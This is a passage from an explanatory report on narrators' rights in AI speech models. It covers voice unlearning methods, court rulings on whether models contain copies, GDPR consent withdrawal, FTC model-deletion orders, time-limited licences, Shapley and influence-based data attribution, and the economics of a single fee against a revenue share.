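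The successful method first gives the original model text without a voice sample, which makes it read in a random voice. The team then trains a copy to respond with that random voice whenever it receives a sample from one of the ten readers, while still training it to imitate everyone else as usual. The readers' score fell to about what two unrelated people would get. Listeners thought speech in other people's voices sounded about as good as before, while speech from the ten readers' samples sounded somewhat worse.

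This prevents imitation, but it doesn't remove what the model learned about English speech from the readers, and it requires more training on their recordings. A narrator who objects only to voice clones might accept that, but one who objects to training would have good reason to be annoyed. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may stop working properly for people whose voices resemble that of a reader it was trained to forget.

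The method may not work as well on other models. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, tried it on a newer one, F5-TTS. It took 430 hours on two graphics processors and lowered the score for ten speakers only from 0.657 to 0.510, while making the model noticeably worse at imitating everyone else. They were comparing it with their own method, so these results call for some caution.

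Their alternative doesn't change the model's parameters. While the model generates speech, extra software compares its internal signals for the unwanted voice with an average from 30 other people, and subtracts much of the difference. The score fell to 0.477 without any training. The software needs only one sample of the person's voice, and it also worked for people who were never in the training data.

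A block like this works only while the company controls the software. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) note that people who download a model can bypass it. They instead changed the parameters of another model, StyleTTS2, and tested how well this worked as more LibriVox readers withdrew. They mainly measured how well similarity scores separated forgotten readers from everyone else, on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. The best result fell from 0.95 for one forgotten reader to 0.77 for 15 and 0.64 for 100.

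Removing even one reader made the model's speech worse when it received a sample of that reader's voice. The share of wrong words rose from 2.7% to 7.9%, and an automatic rating of naturalness fell from 4.27 to 3.38 out of 5. With 100 readers to remove, the voices were so close together that pushing the model away from one tended to push it towards another. A dataset of 10,000 narrators would reach 100 withdrawals if only 1% of them changed their minds.

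A speech recogniser can retain traces of the people it was trained on, even though it doesn't imitate them. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR*, Ok, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a recogniser on 100 speakers and tried to make it forget five. They then tested whether its internal signals still revealed that the five had been in the training data. The test's score for them fell from 60.1% to 52.6%, almost the same as the 52.7% for a model retrained without them. The recogniser's error rate on their words rose slightly, from 8.9% to 9.6%.

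That is closer to what a narrator who objects to training would want. But the team removed the speakers only from the last stage of training. Both the recogniser and the retrained version used for comparison started from HuBERT, a model already trained on LibriSpeech. The experiment therefore doesn't show that anyone could remove a LibriVox reader from HuBERT itself.

### Copies and successor models

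Unlearning changes only the developer's copy of the model. Raon's parameters are public, so anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the old version. The same problem applies to copies of the LibriSpeech dataset. A company that runs its model as an online service can replace the model for all its customers at once.

Removing a narrator from a model doesn't change other models already built from it. If a developer built version 2 from version 1's parameters in 2026 and removes a narrator from version 1 in 2027, version 2 stays the same. Another company may have trained its own model on version 1's synthetic speech without holding the narrator's recording. That company would have no recording to delete and might not know the narrator exists.

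Contracts could help a little if a developer promised to keep a list of the models it built from each dataset and to pass withdrawal requests on to every company it supplied. Neither promise would help with copies of a model that people had downloaded anonymously.

### Whether a model contains a copy

The law could make some of these technical difficulties irrelevant by treating a trained model as a copy of the works inside it. Courts in London and Munich ruled differently on this in November 2025.

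| | Getty v. Stability AI | GEMA v. OpenAI | GEMA v. Suno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | High Court, London | Munich Regional Court | Munich Regional Court |
| Decision | 4 November 2025 | 11 November 2025 | 31 July 2026 |
| Works | Photographs | Lyrics of nine songs | Six musical works |
| Did the model contain copies? | No, and Getty accepted this | Yes | Yes |
| Later position | Appeal listed for 10 November 2026 | Under appeal | Not final when decided |

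Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It then argued that the model was an "infringing copy" which Stability had brought into the country. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), Getty based this argument on the view that making the model there would have involved illegal copying, and did not claim that the parameters stored its photographs.

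In Getty's case against Stability AI, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an infringing copy, but only if it had contained a copy. She found that the model's parameters were the product of the patterns and features learned in training. She allowed Getty to appeal, calling the point "both novel and important", according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The Court of Appeal doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

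GEMA, the German collecting society, showed the Munich Regional Court that ChatGPT could reproduce well-known lyrics in answer to simple requests. The court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that this was copying under German law. According to Conventus Law's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court*, the ruling obliges providers to prevent further infringements, which in practice could mean filters, licences or retraining for future versions.

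GEMA then won a similar case against the music generator Suno over songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Its evidence came from prompts that gave only a song's title, lyrics and musical style. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that GEMA repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times and submitted the closest results. Suno argued that GEMA had deliberately provoked the infringement. The court attributed the infringement to the training data and the model's design, and held that keeping the model on German servers was itself copying. It compared the model to a JPEG or an MP3, which also stores a work imperfectly, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

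The court also held that the European exception for data mining covers extracting information from works, but not keeping reproductions of them inside a model. Suno had trained in the United States, so the court applied US law to the training and rejected fair use as well.

The Suno ruling probably doesn't contradict *Getty* as directly as The Freelance, a journalists' union publication, says it does, because the courts had different facts before them. GEMA got recognisable songs out of Suno's model, while Getty conceded that Stable Diffusion stored no copies. An English judge who saw evidence like GEMA's might well find that a model contained a copy, and a German judge would have less reason to find one if a model had learned only general patterns.

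A narrator would need similar evidence, which means getting a speech model to reproduce part of a recording. That will be difficult for someone who supplied five hours out of 615,000. The Suno case also concerned compositions, not sound recordings. German performers have their own right over copies of their performances, so a narrator could try the same argument, but no court has yet extended it to an audiobook reading.

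### Permission once or continuously

These rulings affect how long a developer needs permission. If a model contains no copy of a recording, the developer copies the recording only while preparing the data and training the model. It needs a licence (or a defence such as fair use) for that period, but can then run the model for ten years without another licence. If a contributor withdraws consent in the second year, copyright law still allows the developer to use the model, unless the contract provides otherwise.

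If the model contains a copy of a work, the developer keeps a copy on every server that runs the model and makes another whenever it installs the model somewhere new. The developer then needs permission for as long as the model operates. When a licence runs out, the developer has to renew it, remove the work from the model or stop using the model where that law applies.

The order against Suno shows what withdrawal could involve. The court prohibited using the six works for training and reproducing them within the model. A filter might stop customers from hearing "Rasputin", but it wouldn't remove the song from the parameters. Suno could retrain the model without the works, try an unlearning method or get a licence. According to Complete Music Update's *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit*, Suno in practice needs a licence for GEMA's whole repertoire, because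 GEMA picked six works only to keep the evidence manageable.

The EU's highest court may settle part of this in *Like Company v. Google*, a case about Gemini's use of news articles. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that one of the court's advisers has suggested Google could be liable for responses that infringe copyright. The adviser's opinion doesn't bind the court. Holding developers liable for what their models produce would also leave open whether they need permission when a model produces nothing that infringes.

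### Withdrawing consent under EU data protection law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a recording is personal data if someone can identify the speaker from it, no matter who owns the copyright.

Under the regulation's principle of purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for specific purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. An audiobook publisher that wants to train a speech model on its catalogue would have to consider how closely training is connected to publishing, what narrators would expect, how training might affect them and what safeguards it could offer. A narrator could argue that building a product that competes for their work is very different from publishing a crime novel. The regulation has looser rules for scientific research, which help a university more clearly than a company selling voices.

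If a company relies on consent, the person can withdraw it at any time, even if a contract says it's irrevocable, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing was. The company then has to stop using the data and, unless it has another legal ground for keeping it, delete it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful, so if a narrator withdraws in 2026, a developer's training in 2025 with valid consent was still lawful.

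Companies can often avoid relying on consent, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also lets them use personal data when a contract with the person requires it, or when they have a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't override. Someone hired to record training data may have such a contract. A narrator whose publisher relies on legitimate interests has no consent to withdraw but can object, and the publisher must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed confirming in law that AI developers can rely on legitimate interests, which would leave fewer people able to withdraw consent.

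Deleting the recordings does not delete the model trained on them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024, after Ireland's regulator asked when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The board answered that regulators must decide case by case, and that a model is anonymous only if the chances of extracting people's data from it directly and of obtaining that data by using it are both insignificant.

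The board gave a voice clone as an example of a model that isn't anonymous. A developer who adapts a model to mimic one person from their recordings intends it to produce something that relates to that person. If consent was the company's only legal ground, a narrator who withdraws it has a strong argument that the company must switch off the clone.

The answer is less clear for foundation voice models. The board told regulators to consider whether a model resists attacks that reveal who was in its training data. Ok and colleagues tested this, and a developer could use a result like theirs to argue that its model is anonymous. A narrator could reply that passing one test is weak evidence that the model resists other attacks, and that only the developer has enough access to run most of them.

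If a model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the board thought this could be true even if the developer had used the original data unlawfully. If it isn't anonymous, regulators can order the developer to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible and the step is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. If one person objected to a model trained on 10,000 people's recordings, a regulator would probably hesitate to order the model's deletion, and might more readily require the developer to remove that person's recordings at the next retraining.

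### US orders to delete models

In several settlements, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models after accusing them of collecting or keeping data improperly.

| Company and year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misleading users of a photo app about face recognition and deletion | Certain photos and face data, and the models it had developed with users' photos |
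| WW International, 2022 | Collecting children's data in a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The data, and algorithms derived from it |
| Amazon, 2023 | Keeping children's Alexa recordings too long and failing to honour deletion requests | Certain recordings and inactive child accounts |

The Amazon settlement is the closest to a dispute over narrators' voices, but its remedy was also the most limited. Amazon paid $25 million and had to stop using the recordings covered by the order to train its algorithms, but the announced terms didn't require it to destroy speech models it had already trained. Everalbum had to delete its models, but by then it had renamed itself Paravision and said that its latest face recognition model didn't use Everalbum users' photos, so the order may have affected it less than it appears.

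These orders are a remedy for misconduct, so a narrator who signed a clear licence, took the fee and later changed their mind couldn't rely on them. The FTC also decides which companies to pursue, so an individual can complain but can't force it to act. If a court granted the Illinois narrators' demand that companies destroy or retrain their models, private plaintiffs would have a similar remedy.

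The possibility of such an order, though, gives developers a good reason to keep track of which recordings went into which model. A developer that has done so can offer to retrain without the disputed recordings. Otherwise, deleting the whole model may be the only way to comply.

### Licences with an end date

Contributors can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on an end date at the start. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins confirmed a deal that let an AI company train on some of its older non-fiction books for three years. Bloomberg identified the company as Microsoft. The company would pay $5,000 per book, split equally between author and publisher, and authors could refuse. The comedy writer Daniel Kibblesmith made the offer public and turned it down.

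A three-year licence to train can end without affecting the finished model if the contract limits only training and not use of the model.

| After the last day, can the developer... | Contract limits only training | Contract also limits use of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the files? | Usually not | No |
| Train on them again? | No | No |
| Sell access to the existing model? | Probably | No |
| Build a successor from its parameters? | Probably | No, if the contract covers successors |
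| Leave finished products on sale, such as an audiobook in a synthetic voice? | Probably | Only if the contract allows it |

HarperCollins hasn't published its contract, so outsiders can't tell what happens to a model trained in the licence's second year. The licence reportedly prevents a model from quoting more than 200 words in a row or 5% of a book, which protects book sales but doesn't require anyone to stop using the model. If the contract doesn't cover existing models, the answer could depend on whether a court follows the London or Munich rulings. Under the reasoning in *Getty*, the London case, a model that stores no text could stay in use after 2027 without a new licence, but the Munich rulings would still require one for any passage the model had memorised.

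A contract that limits use of the model is better for contributors but harder to manage. If 10,000 narrators signed three-year licences on different days, the developer would have to retire or retrain the model when the first licence expired. Giving every licence the same end date would solve this. The developer could also start training a replacement a year before that date and ask all the narrators whether they wanted their recordings included.

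Retiring a model after three years may not be much of a sacrifice for developers, who often replace models sooner, as Suno agreed to do in its settlement with Warner Music. Contributors have more reason to worry about a contract that lets the developer build the replacement from the retired model's parameters, because the end date then makes very little difference.

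## How much value one recording adds, and for how long

A developer that asks 10,000 narrators to renew their licences has to decide what each recording is worth. A recording's worth is much easier to determine for a voice clone than for a foundation voice model.

Customers choose a clone by name, and the software logs what they generate with it, so the income can be traced to one person. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), a paper on music generators, calls this kind of logging input-based attribution. More generally, data attribution means estimating how much each piece of training data contributed to a model or an output.

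Even a clone's income can overstate what its speaker added. Suppose a popular voice brings in $100,000 a year and the speaker withdraws it. Many customers will pick another voice from the same library, so the company may lose only $20,000 of that. The clone also runs on a general model that learned from other people's recordings.

A foundation voice model is trained on thousands of speakers, most of whom the developer could replace. The closest thing to a measurement is the VoiceBox experiment, in which retraining the model without ten LibriVox readers hardly affected its speech. Together, the ten had supplied only a little over three of its 50,000 hours of training audio.

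An image model can lose much of its training data with little visible effect. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026), Sony researchers retrained an image generator without a random 40% of its pictures. The original and retrained models produced very similar images when given the same random starting point.

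So a developer would hardly be worse off if it lost any one narrator, but it would have no model if it lost them all. Any rule for dividing the money has to account for both.

### Three narrators and two rules

The simplest rule is leave-one-out value, which is the full model's value minus the value of a model trained without a given contributor. In an invented example, a model has three narrators. A and B sound alike, and C sounds different.

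| Recordings in the model | Value |
|---|---|
| A | 60 |
| B | 60 |
| C | 30 |
| A and B | 70 |
| A and C | 90 |
| B and C | 90 |
| A, B and C | 100 |

The full model is worth 100. Without A, it is worth 90, so A's leave-one-out value is 10. B's is also 10. Without C, the model is worth 70, so C's is 30. These values add up to only 50. The other 50 is value that A and B duplicate. It remains when only one of them is removed, so it isn't counted in either's leave-one-out value.

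The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, distributes the whole amount. The narrators join the model one at a time, and each gets credit for the increase in value when they join. A narrator's Shapley value is their average credit over every possible order of joining.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 10 | 30 |
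| B, A, C | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| **Average** | **35** | **35** | **30** |

For contributor i among n contributors, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S with i) − V(S) ]

S is each group of contributors that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of people in it, and V(S) is the value of a model trained only on that group's contributions. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the people in S join before i. For A, this gives ⅓ × 60 (joining first) + ⅙ × 10 (after B) + ⅙ × 60 (after C) + ⅓ × 10 (after both) = 35.

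Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It distributes all the value, pays two people equally if they would add the same amount to every group, and pays nothing to someone who never adds anything. And if a model earns money in two separate markets, a person's share of the total equals the sum of their shares in each. *Data Shapley* (2019) adapted the rule to training data and rejected leave-one-out because that method doesn't meet the paper's conditions for fair valuation.

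A developer could still defend leave-one-out on the grounds that it pays each narrator what the developer would lose if that narrator left, and buyers rarely pay more than that for something they can easily replace. A and B could reply that the developer would lose 70 if they both left. If they bargained together and split the proceeds, they could ask for up to 35 each, the same as their Shapley values. Choosing a rule therefore partly requires a value judgment about whether narrators should be paid less because someone else sounds like them.

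The result also depends on who counts as a contributor. The recordings can't become a model without the developer's engineering and computing. If the example includes the developer as a fourth contributor, the Shapley values become 58.3 for the developer, 15 for C, and 13.3 each for A and B. C now gets more than either A or B. The developer takes half of the 30 that C adds, but about 62% of the 70 that A and B add, because it needs only one of them to get most of that value.

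### Why developers can't calculate this exactly

The three-narrator example needed values for seven models. Twenty narrators would need more than a million, and for 10,000 narrators, the number of models would have over 3,000 digits. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* that the exact calculation often takes exponential time, meaning each extra contributor roughly doubles the work.

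Leave-one-out needs only one extra training run per narrator, but that is still far too many. The larger Raon model took 9,000 hours of processor time to train, so the runs for 10,000 narrators would take 90 million hours. The results would also be unreliable, because two training runs on identical data differ by chance, and that difference could easily be larger than the effect of one narrator.

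To save work, the developer can sample some orders at random, measure what each narrator adds in those orders, and take the average. This requires far fewer models than an exact calculation, but 100 orders of 10,000 narrators still involve up to a million training runs. Jia and colleagues proposed algorithms that need fewer. A developer could also sort the narrators into 20 groups by accent or language, use small models to estimate each group's value, and divide that value equally among the group's members. That might be practical, but the choice of groups would affect everyone's pay.

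Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. They estimate how a model's error on one example would change if a particular training clip had counted slightly less. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation is:

Influence of clip z on output z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

L is the model's error. The gradient, ∇L, is the direction of parameter change that increases the error fastest. If the gradients for a training clip and an output point the same way, the score is high, because learning from the clip also made the model better at producing the output. H, the Hessian, corrects for how sharply the error curves in each direction.

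The number of entries in H is the square of the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, that is a billion billion entries, so researchers approximate H. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the parameters would reduce the error, but developers usually stop before that.

An influence function approximates leave-one-out, so even a perfect one would have the same weakness and give A and B only 10 each.

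### Testing attribution on text and music

Attribution is hard to check because nobody knows which training data a large model learned something from. To create cases where they did know, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that contained a particular kind of grammar or a particular fact. If only the model trained on all the data learned that grammar or fact, the removed sentences were probably responsible, and a good attribution method should find them.

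For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the right set. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did, while an ordinary keyword search found them every time. For facts, the best figure was 35%. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, so the methods weren't choosing at random. But the paper warns that such mistakes could lead to "unfair compensation". Repeating its experiments would also take about 730 hours of graphics-processor time, even on these small models.

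The largest test on music is *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, by another Sony team (Choi, Koo and colleagues, 2025). They trained a text-to-music model on 115,000 tracks, about 4,356 hours. Removing each track in turn wasn't feasible, so they made the model unlearn a song it had generated, then measured which training tracks it had become worse at reconstructing. Those tracks had presumably influenced the song.

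To check the method, the researchers made the model unlearn 40 of its training tracks, one at a time. The removed track should have ranked first each time, and with the best settings it did. With another setting, which treated the silence added to short tracks as part of the music, it ranked about 6,600th on average. This test is fairly easy because it resembles finding the source of an exact copy. Tracing the sources of a new song that draws a little on thousands of tracks is harder, and the researchers had no right answers to compare with in that case.

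The method is also expensive. Scoring all the tracks for one song took about five hours on eight high-end processors, which Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the* (2026) estimates cost about $250. By comparison, a voice owner earns about $12 at the default ElevenLabs rate when a customer generates a whole novel in that voice. The article also criticises press reports that the technology could credit a song as 30% Beatles and 10% Queen. The method produces a score for each track, and nobody has shown how to turn those scores into percentages.

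*Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what attribution scores contain. The researchers took four versions of two existing music generators, trained them further on 30,000 ten-second clips, and applied six attribution methods to 480 generated pieces. Every method's scores combined a clip's influence on everything the model produced, on a group of similar outputs, and on one particular piece. The influence on everything the model produced accounted for about 1% to 65% of the variation in scores, depending on the method and model.

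The researchers then removed the 3,000 highest-scoring clips, a tenth of the data, and retrained the models. This lowered the probability the models gave to the affected pieces more than removing 3,000 random clips did, so the scores reflected real influence. But the probability of each unit of sound fell by about 2% at most. The models had already learned from other music before the experiment, which may explain why removing a tenth of the new clips mattered so little.

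A musician could earn money from a customer's jazz track mainly because their clip influences everything the model makes. Han and colleagues suggest that this general influence fits a payment for training better than a royalty on one song. But separating it out requires choosing how to group the model's outputs. When they grouped the outputs by the model's own patterns instead of by genre, about half of the 50 top-ranked clips for a piece changed under three of the methods. An engineer's choice of grouping could therefore change which of two musicians earns more in royalties.

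Methods that work without the developer's help look for similarities between a generated song and existing recordings. To test these methods, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TrueMuse*, further trained 648 models on one to six known clips each, hid the clips among 228,000 others, and tried to find them from the generated music. The best method put 44% of the right clips in its top ten, and average results were worse for models trained on six clips than for those trained on three. Tracing the recordings used by a commercial model trained on millions would presumably be much harder.

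There seems to be no comparable published test on a speech model, so nobody knows yet how well these methods would work for narrators.

### Whether anyone gets paid this way

STIM's collective licence for songs comes closest. The Swedish society divides the training money equally among all the works in the licence. It plans to divide the money from generated songs according to attribution, which it calls "a relatively new and untested method". If attribution proves unreliable, it will divide that money according to how the service used the works in training. The scheme began as a pilot with a limited number of works, according to the music distributor RouteNote.

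The licence requires an independent attribution service, and CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* names Sureel as the preferred provider. In June 2026 Warner Music announced that it was buying Sureel. ArtistDirect's *Warner Music Group Acquires AI Attribution Startup Sureel AI* (2026) says Sureel will keep operating as an independent platform. But Warner owns a music publisher, and songwriters signed to its competitors may want somebody else to check the attribution scores.

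Other schemes are at an earlier stage. SOCAN, the Canadian music rights society, and the company Musical AI agreed in July 2026 to explore attribution, but Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) points out that this doesn't yet create a royalty system. Pyo (2026) reports in *Korean startup targets 'legal AI music' via copyright tracking* that the head of the South Korean start-up Neutune considers the technology ready and sees consent and licensing as the remaining problems. The published tests give little support for his view of the technology.

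None of these schemes covers narrators, and Ethovox's agreement shares money according to hours of audio. The Shapley rule pays interchangeable people equally, so if most narrators in a large dataset are interchangeable, sharing by hours should come close to the Shapley result with almost no computation. In the three-narrator example, an equal split gives each person 33.3, within four points of every Shapley value, whereas leave-one-out would pay C three times as much as A.

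Dividing payment by hours recorded works badly when contributors aren't interchangeable. If a dataset has 9,990 American narrators and ten Welsh speakers, the ten may be the only reason the model can speak Welsh, so they would have a good case for a separate payment pool.

### How a recording loses value

Valavi and co-authors argue in *Time and the Value of Data* (2022) that data lose value when the world they describe keeps changing. A shop's sales records from 2019 are a poor guide to what people will buy in 2026. They think that for such businesses a steady flow of new data matters more than a large stock of old data, and that a company may do better by discarding its least relevant data.

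Speech changes more slowly than shopping habits. A speech recogniser needs to learn new names and slang, but somebody who read Dickens aloud in 2006 pronounced nearly all the words as a narrator would today. Developers were still training on LibriSpeech in 2026. Old recordings are more likely to be limited by their sound quality or style than by dated pronunciation. For instance, a careful reading of a Victorian novel is a poor model for a chatty customer service agent.

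A recording can also lose value when other recordings are added. Before B joined the three-narrator model, A and C together were worth 90, and A's value was 60 under both the leave-one-out and Shapley rules. After B joined, A's value fell to 10 under leave-one-out and 35 under Shapley, although A's recording had not changed. In a growing dataset, this effect probably matters more than the recording's age.

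The value of real speech also depends on how much of it the developer already has. *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (2026) describes a speech recogniser adapted to a new kind of speech. With 25 hours of synthetic speech and no real speech of that kind, it got 22.1% of words wrong. One hour of real speech cut this to 16.8%. Four more hours cut it to 14.6%, so each helped, on average, about a tenth as much as the first.

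### How value passes to later models

Three kinds of reuse work against this loss, and a contributor has a different chance of tracing each one.

| Reuse | What carries over | Whether a contributor could trace it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model on the same dataset | The recordings themselves | If the developer names its datasets |
| Training an old model further | The old model's parameters | If the developer names the old model |
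| Training a new model on an old one's output | Patterns in the synthetic speech | Rarely, unless both developers keep records |

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyses 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and traces family trees from each adapted model back to the one it started from. Some families are large, and their members tend to have similar traits. Model descriptions get shorter and more standardised with each generation, and licences tend to shift from restrictive commercial terms to more open ones. A contributor who wants to trace a recording through several generations of models will therefore have less documentation at each step.

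These trees leave a lot out. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), another study of Hugging Face, counts a model as derived only if it reuses another model's parameters, so a model trained from scratch on another's synthetic speech would count as having no parent. The trees also omit private models. And while a tree can show that version 3 came from version 1, it doesn't show how much of version 3's value came from version 1.

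The fraction of its value that each version gets from the one before could matter a great deal. If a narrator accounts for 1% of version 1's value, and each new version gets half its value from the one before, the narrator's share falls to 0.5% of version 2 and 0.25% of version 3. But if the three versions earn $1 million, $4 million and $16 million, the narrator's part rises from $10,000 to $20,000 and then $40,000. If each version got only a tenth of its value from the last, the narrator's part of version 3 would be $1,600. Nobody appears to have measured this fraction for a speech model.

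### Whether synthetic speech can replace new recordings

If developers can generate their own training data, they may need fewer new recordings, and the old ones could stay useful for longer. In *Training Text-to-Speech Model with Purely Synthetic Data* (2025), researchers used existing speech models to generate a dataset with as many speakers and texts as a real one, then trained a new text-to-speech model on it. The results could rival those from real recordings, and they improved when the synthetic speakers were more varied.

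Most of the other evidence comes from speech recognition, where synthetic speech works well as a supplement. *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?* (2026) reports that a recogniser trained on synthetic speech and only 25% of the real recordings matched one trained on all of them. But in the experiment with 25 hours of synthetic speech and one hour of real speech, raising the synthetic part to 54 hours increased the error rate from 16.8% to 20.3%.

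Synthetic speech is a worse substitute for real recordings when the voices are unusual. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), a recogniser trained on synthetic children's speech got 2.1% of words wrong on other synthetic speech but 16.4% on real children's speech. One trained on real children's speech got 8.8% wrong. For people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech hard to control, *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation* (2026) found a smaller gap between synthetic and real training data, but real recordings still gave the best results.

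Michael Kaplan, the actor who expects steady demand for dataset recordings, may therefore be right about recordings of children, rare accents and small languages, but too hopeful about standard American narration. But these experiments measure error rates, and there seem to be no figures on how many recording jobs developers have replaced.

Replacing a recording session with synthetic speech also makes it harder to decide whom to credit. Suppose B in the three-narrator example is a synthetic voice that the developer generated from A's recordings. The model values stay the same, so the Shapley rule still assigns 35 each to A and B, and the developer can claim B's share because it made B. Tracing B back to A would raise A's share to 70. None of the music experiments tested whether an attribution method could trace synthetic audio back to the recordings used to generate it.

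## Whether a single fee can be a fair price

A narrator and a developer have to agree on a fee before anyone knows what the recording will add to a model, and judging by the attribution experiments, they may never find out. A single fee can still be fair. People sell film scripts and oil rights on similar terms, and a seller who accepted a sensible price for something unlikely to make much money wasn't cheated just because it later did. But the price has to reflect the odds of success at the time of the sale, and both sides need a reasonable idea of those odds.

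### What future payments are worth today

A dollar now is worth more than a dollar next year, because its owner can invest it in the meantime. To compare a fee with a stream of later payments, economists convert the stream into its present value:

PV = C/(1 + r) + C/(1 + r)² + … + C/(1 + r)ᵀ = C × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ᵀ] / r

C is the yearly payment, T is the number of payments, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return someone gives up by waiting to be paid. The first payment comes a year from now.

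Suppose a developer offers a narrator either $1,200 now or a share of revenue. There is a 10% chance that the model succeeds and the share pays $4,000 a year for five years. Otherwise, the share pays nothing. At a 10% discount rate, the five payments have a present value of $15,163. A 10% chance of receiving them is worth $1,516 on average, which is $316 more than the fee, but there is a 90% chance that the narrator would be better off with the fee.

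The choice depends heavily on the odds and on how long the model earns money. This table gives the average value of the share under different assumptions:

| Chance of success | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $497 | $758 | $1,229 | $1,703 |
| 10% | $995 | $1,516 | $2,458 | $3,405 |
| 20% | $1,989 | $3,033 | $4,916 | $6,811 |

Doubling the chance of success doubles the value of the share, but doubling the model's life from five years to ten adds only 62%, because later payments are worth less today. With a five-year life, the share is worth more than the fee on average if the chance of success is above about 7.9%. So it's more useful for a narrator to find out whether the model already has customers than whether it might still be running in 2046.

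The better choice also depends on the narrator's finances. Someone paying 25% interest on a credit card should discount future payments at 25%, which cuts the share's value to $1,076 and makes the fee the better choice. Caution about risk also lowers the share's value, especially for narrators with less money. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth brings the same extra satisfaction. On that assumption, a narrator with $20,000 would value the share at about $1,160 and take the fee, while one with $50,000 would value it at about $1,340 and take the share. A developer that understands this can offer less to the people who most need the money.

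A developer's investors usually own parts of many companies, so they can bear the risk of failure more easily than a narrator can. This is a decent argument for paying a fee, but it supports a fee close to $1,516. A narrator could also spread the risk by accepting shares from twenty unrelated companies, and those shares would pay more than the fees about 61% of the time. But few narrators get twenty offers, and AI companies tend to do well or badly together.

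### Why the fee may be too low

The calculation assumes both sides know the odds. Suppose the developer has already signed a large customer and knows the chance of success is 30%. The share is then worth $4,549, but a narrator who assumes 10% would consider a $1,600 fee generous.

Record companies often say that "nobody knows" which recordings will sell, according to the UK government's *Rights reversion and contract adjustment* (2023), a study of musicians' contracts. If so, uncertainty about sales doesn't favour either side much, although a label that has released thousands of records can guess better than a new singer. AI developers can't be sure a model will sell either, but they know whether they plan to build a speech recogniser or a voice clone, and narrators often don't know this.

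A narrator can get a hint of how much revenue a developer expects by asking to swap part of the fee for a small share of that revenue. A developer that expects little should be happy to agree. If it refuses, it may expect the model to do well, or it may want to avoid the paperwork.

Contracts also can't price uses that nobody has thought of. A revenue share helps, because it can grow when a new use brings in money, but a percentage that looks fair in 2026 could be out of date by 2046. The UK government study puts the average royalty for featured artists at 5% of the retail price in the 1960s and about 26% for streaming under a modern exclusive contract. Many older contracts last as long as the copyright, so a singer could still be on a rate that a label set when it had to press and ship records.

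Bargaining power can lower the fee even when everyone is well informed. According to the UK study, creators usually want contracts more than companies need any one creator, and companies can afford better legal advice. The extreme case is monopsony, where there is only one buyer. Suppose this buyer has hired ten narrators at $1,000 each and an eleventh wants $1,100. If everyone has to get the same rate, hiring her costs $2,100: her fee plus an extra $100 for each of the others. The buyer will turn her away even if her recording would add $1,500 to the model's value, because hiring fewer people keeps the fee at $1,000.

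### How other people's data lower the price

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) gives a different reason for low prices. In its first example, two users of an online platform have closely related personal data, and information about each user is worth 1 to the platform. The first user values her privacy at only ½, so the platform can profitably buy her data. Her data also reveal nearly everything about the second user, who now has little privacy left to protect and will sell his data for almost nothing. Once he sells, his data reveal nearly everything about her, so her price also falls to almost nothing.

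In the general model, a user's lowest acceptable price is:

Lowest price = v × (what the platform knows if she sells − what it would know anyway)

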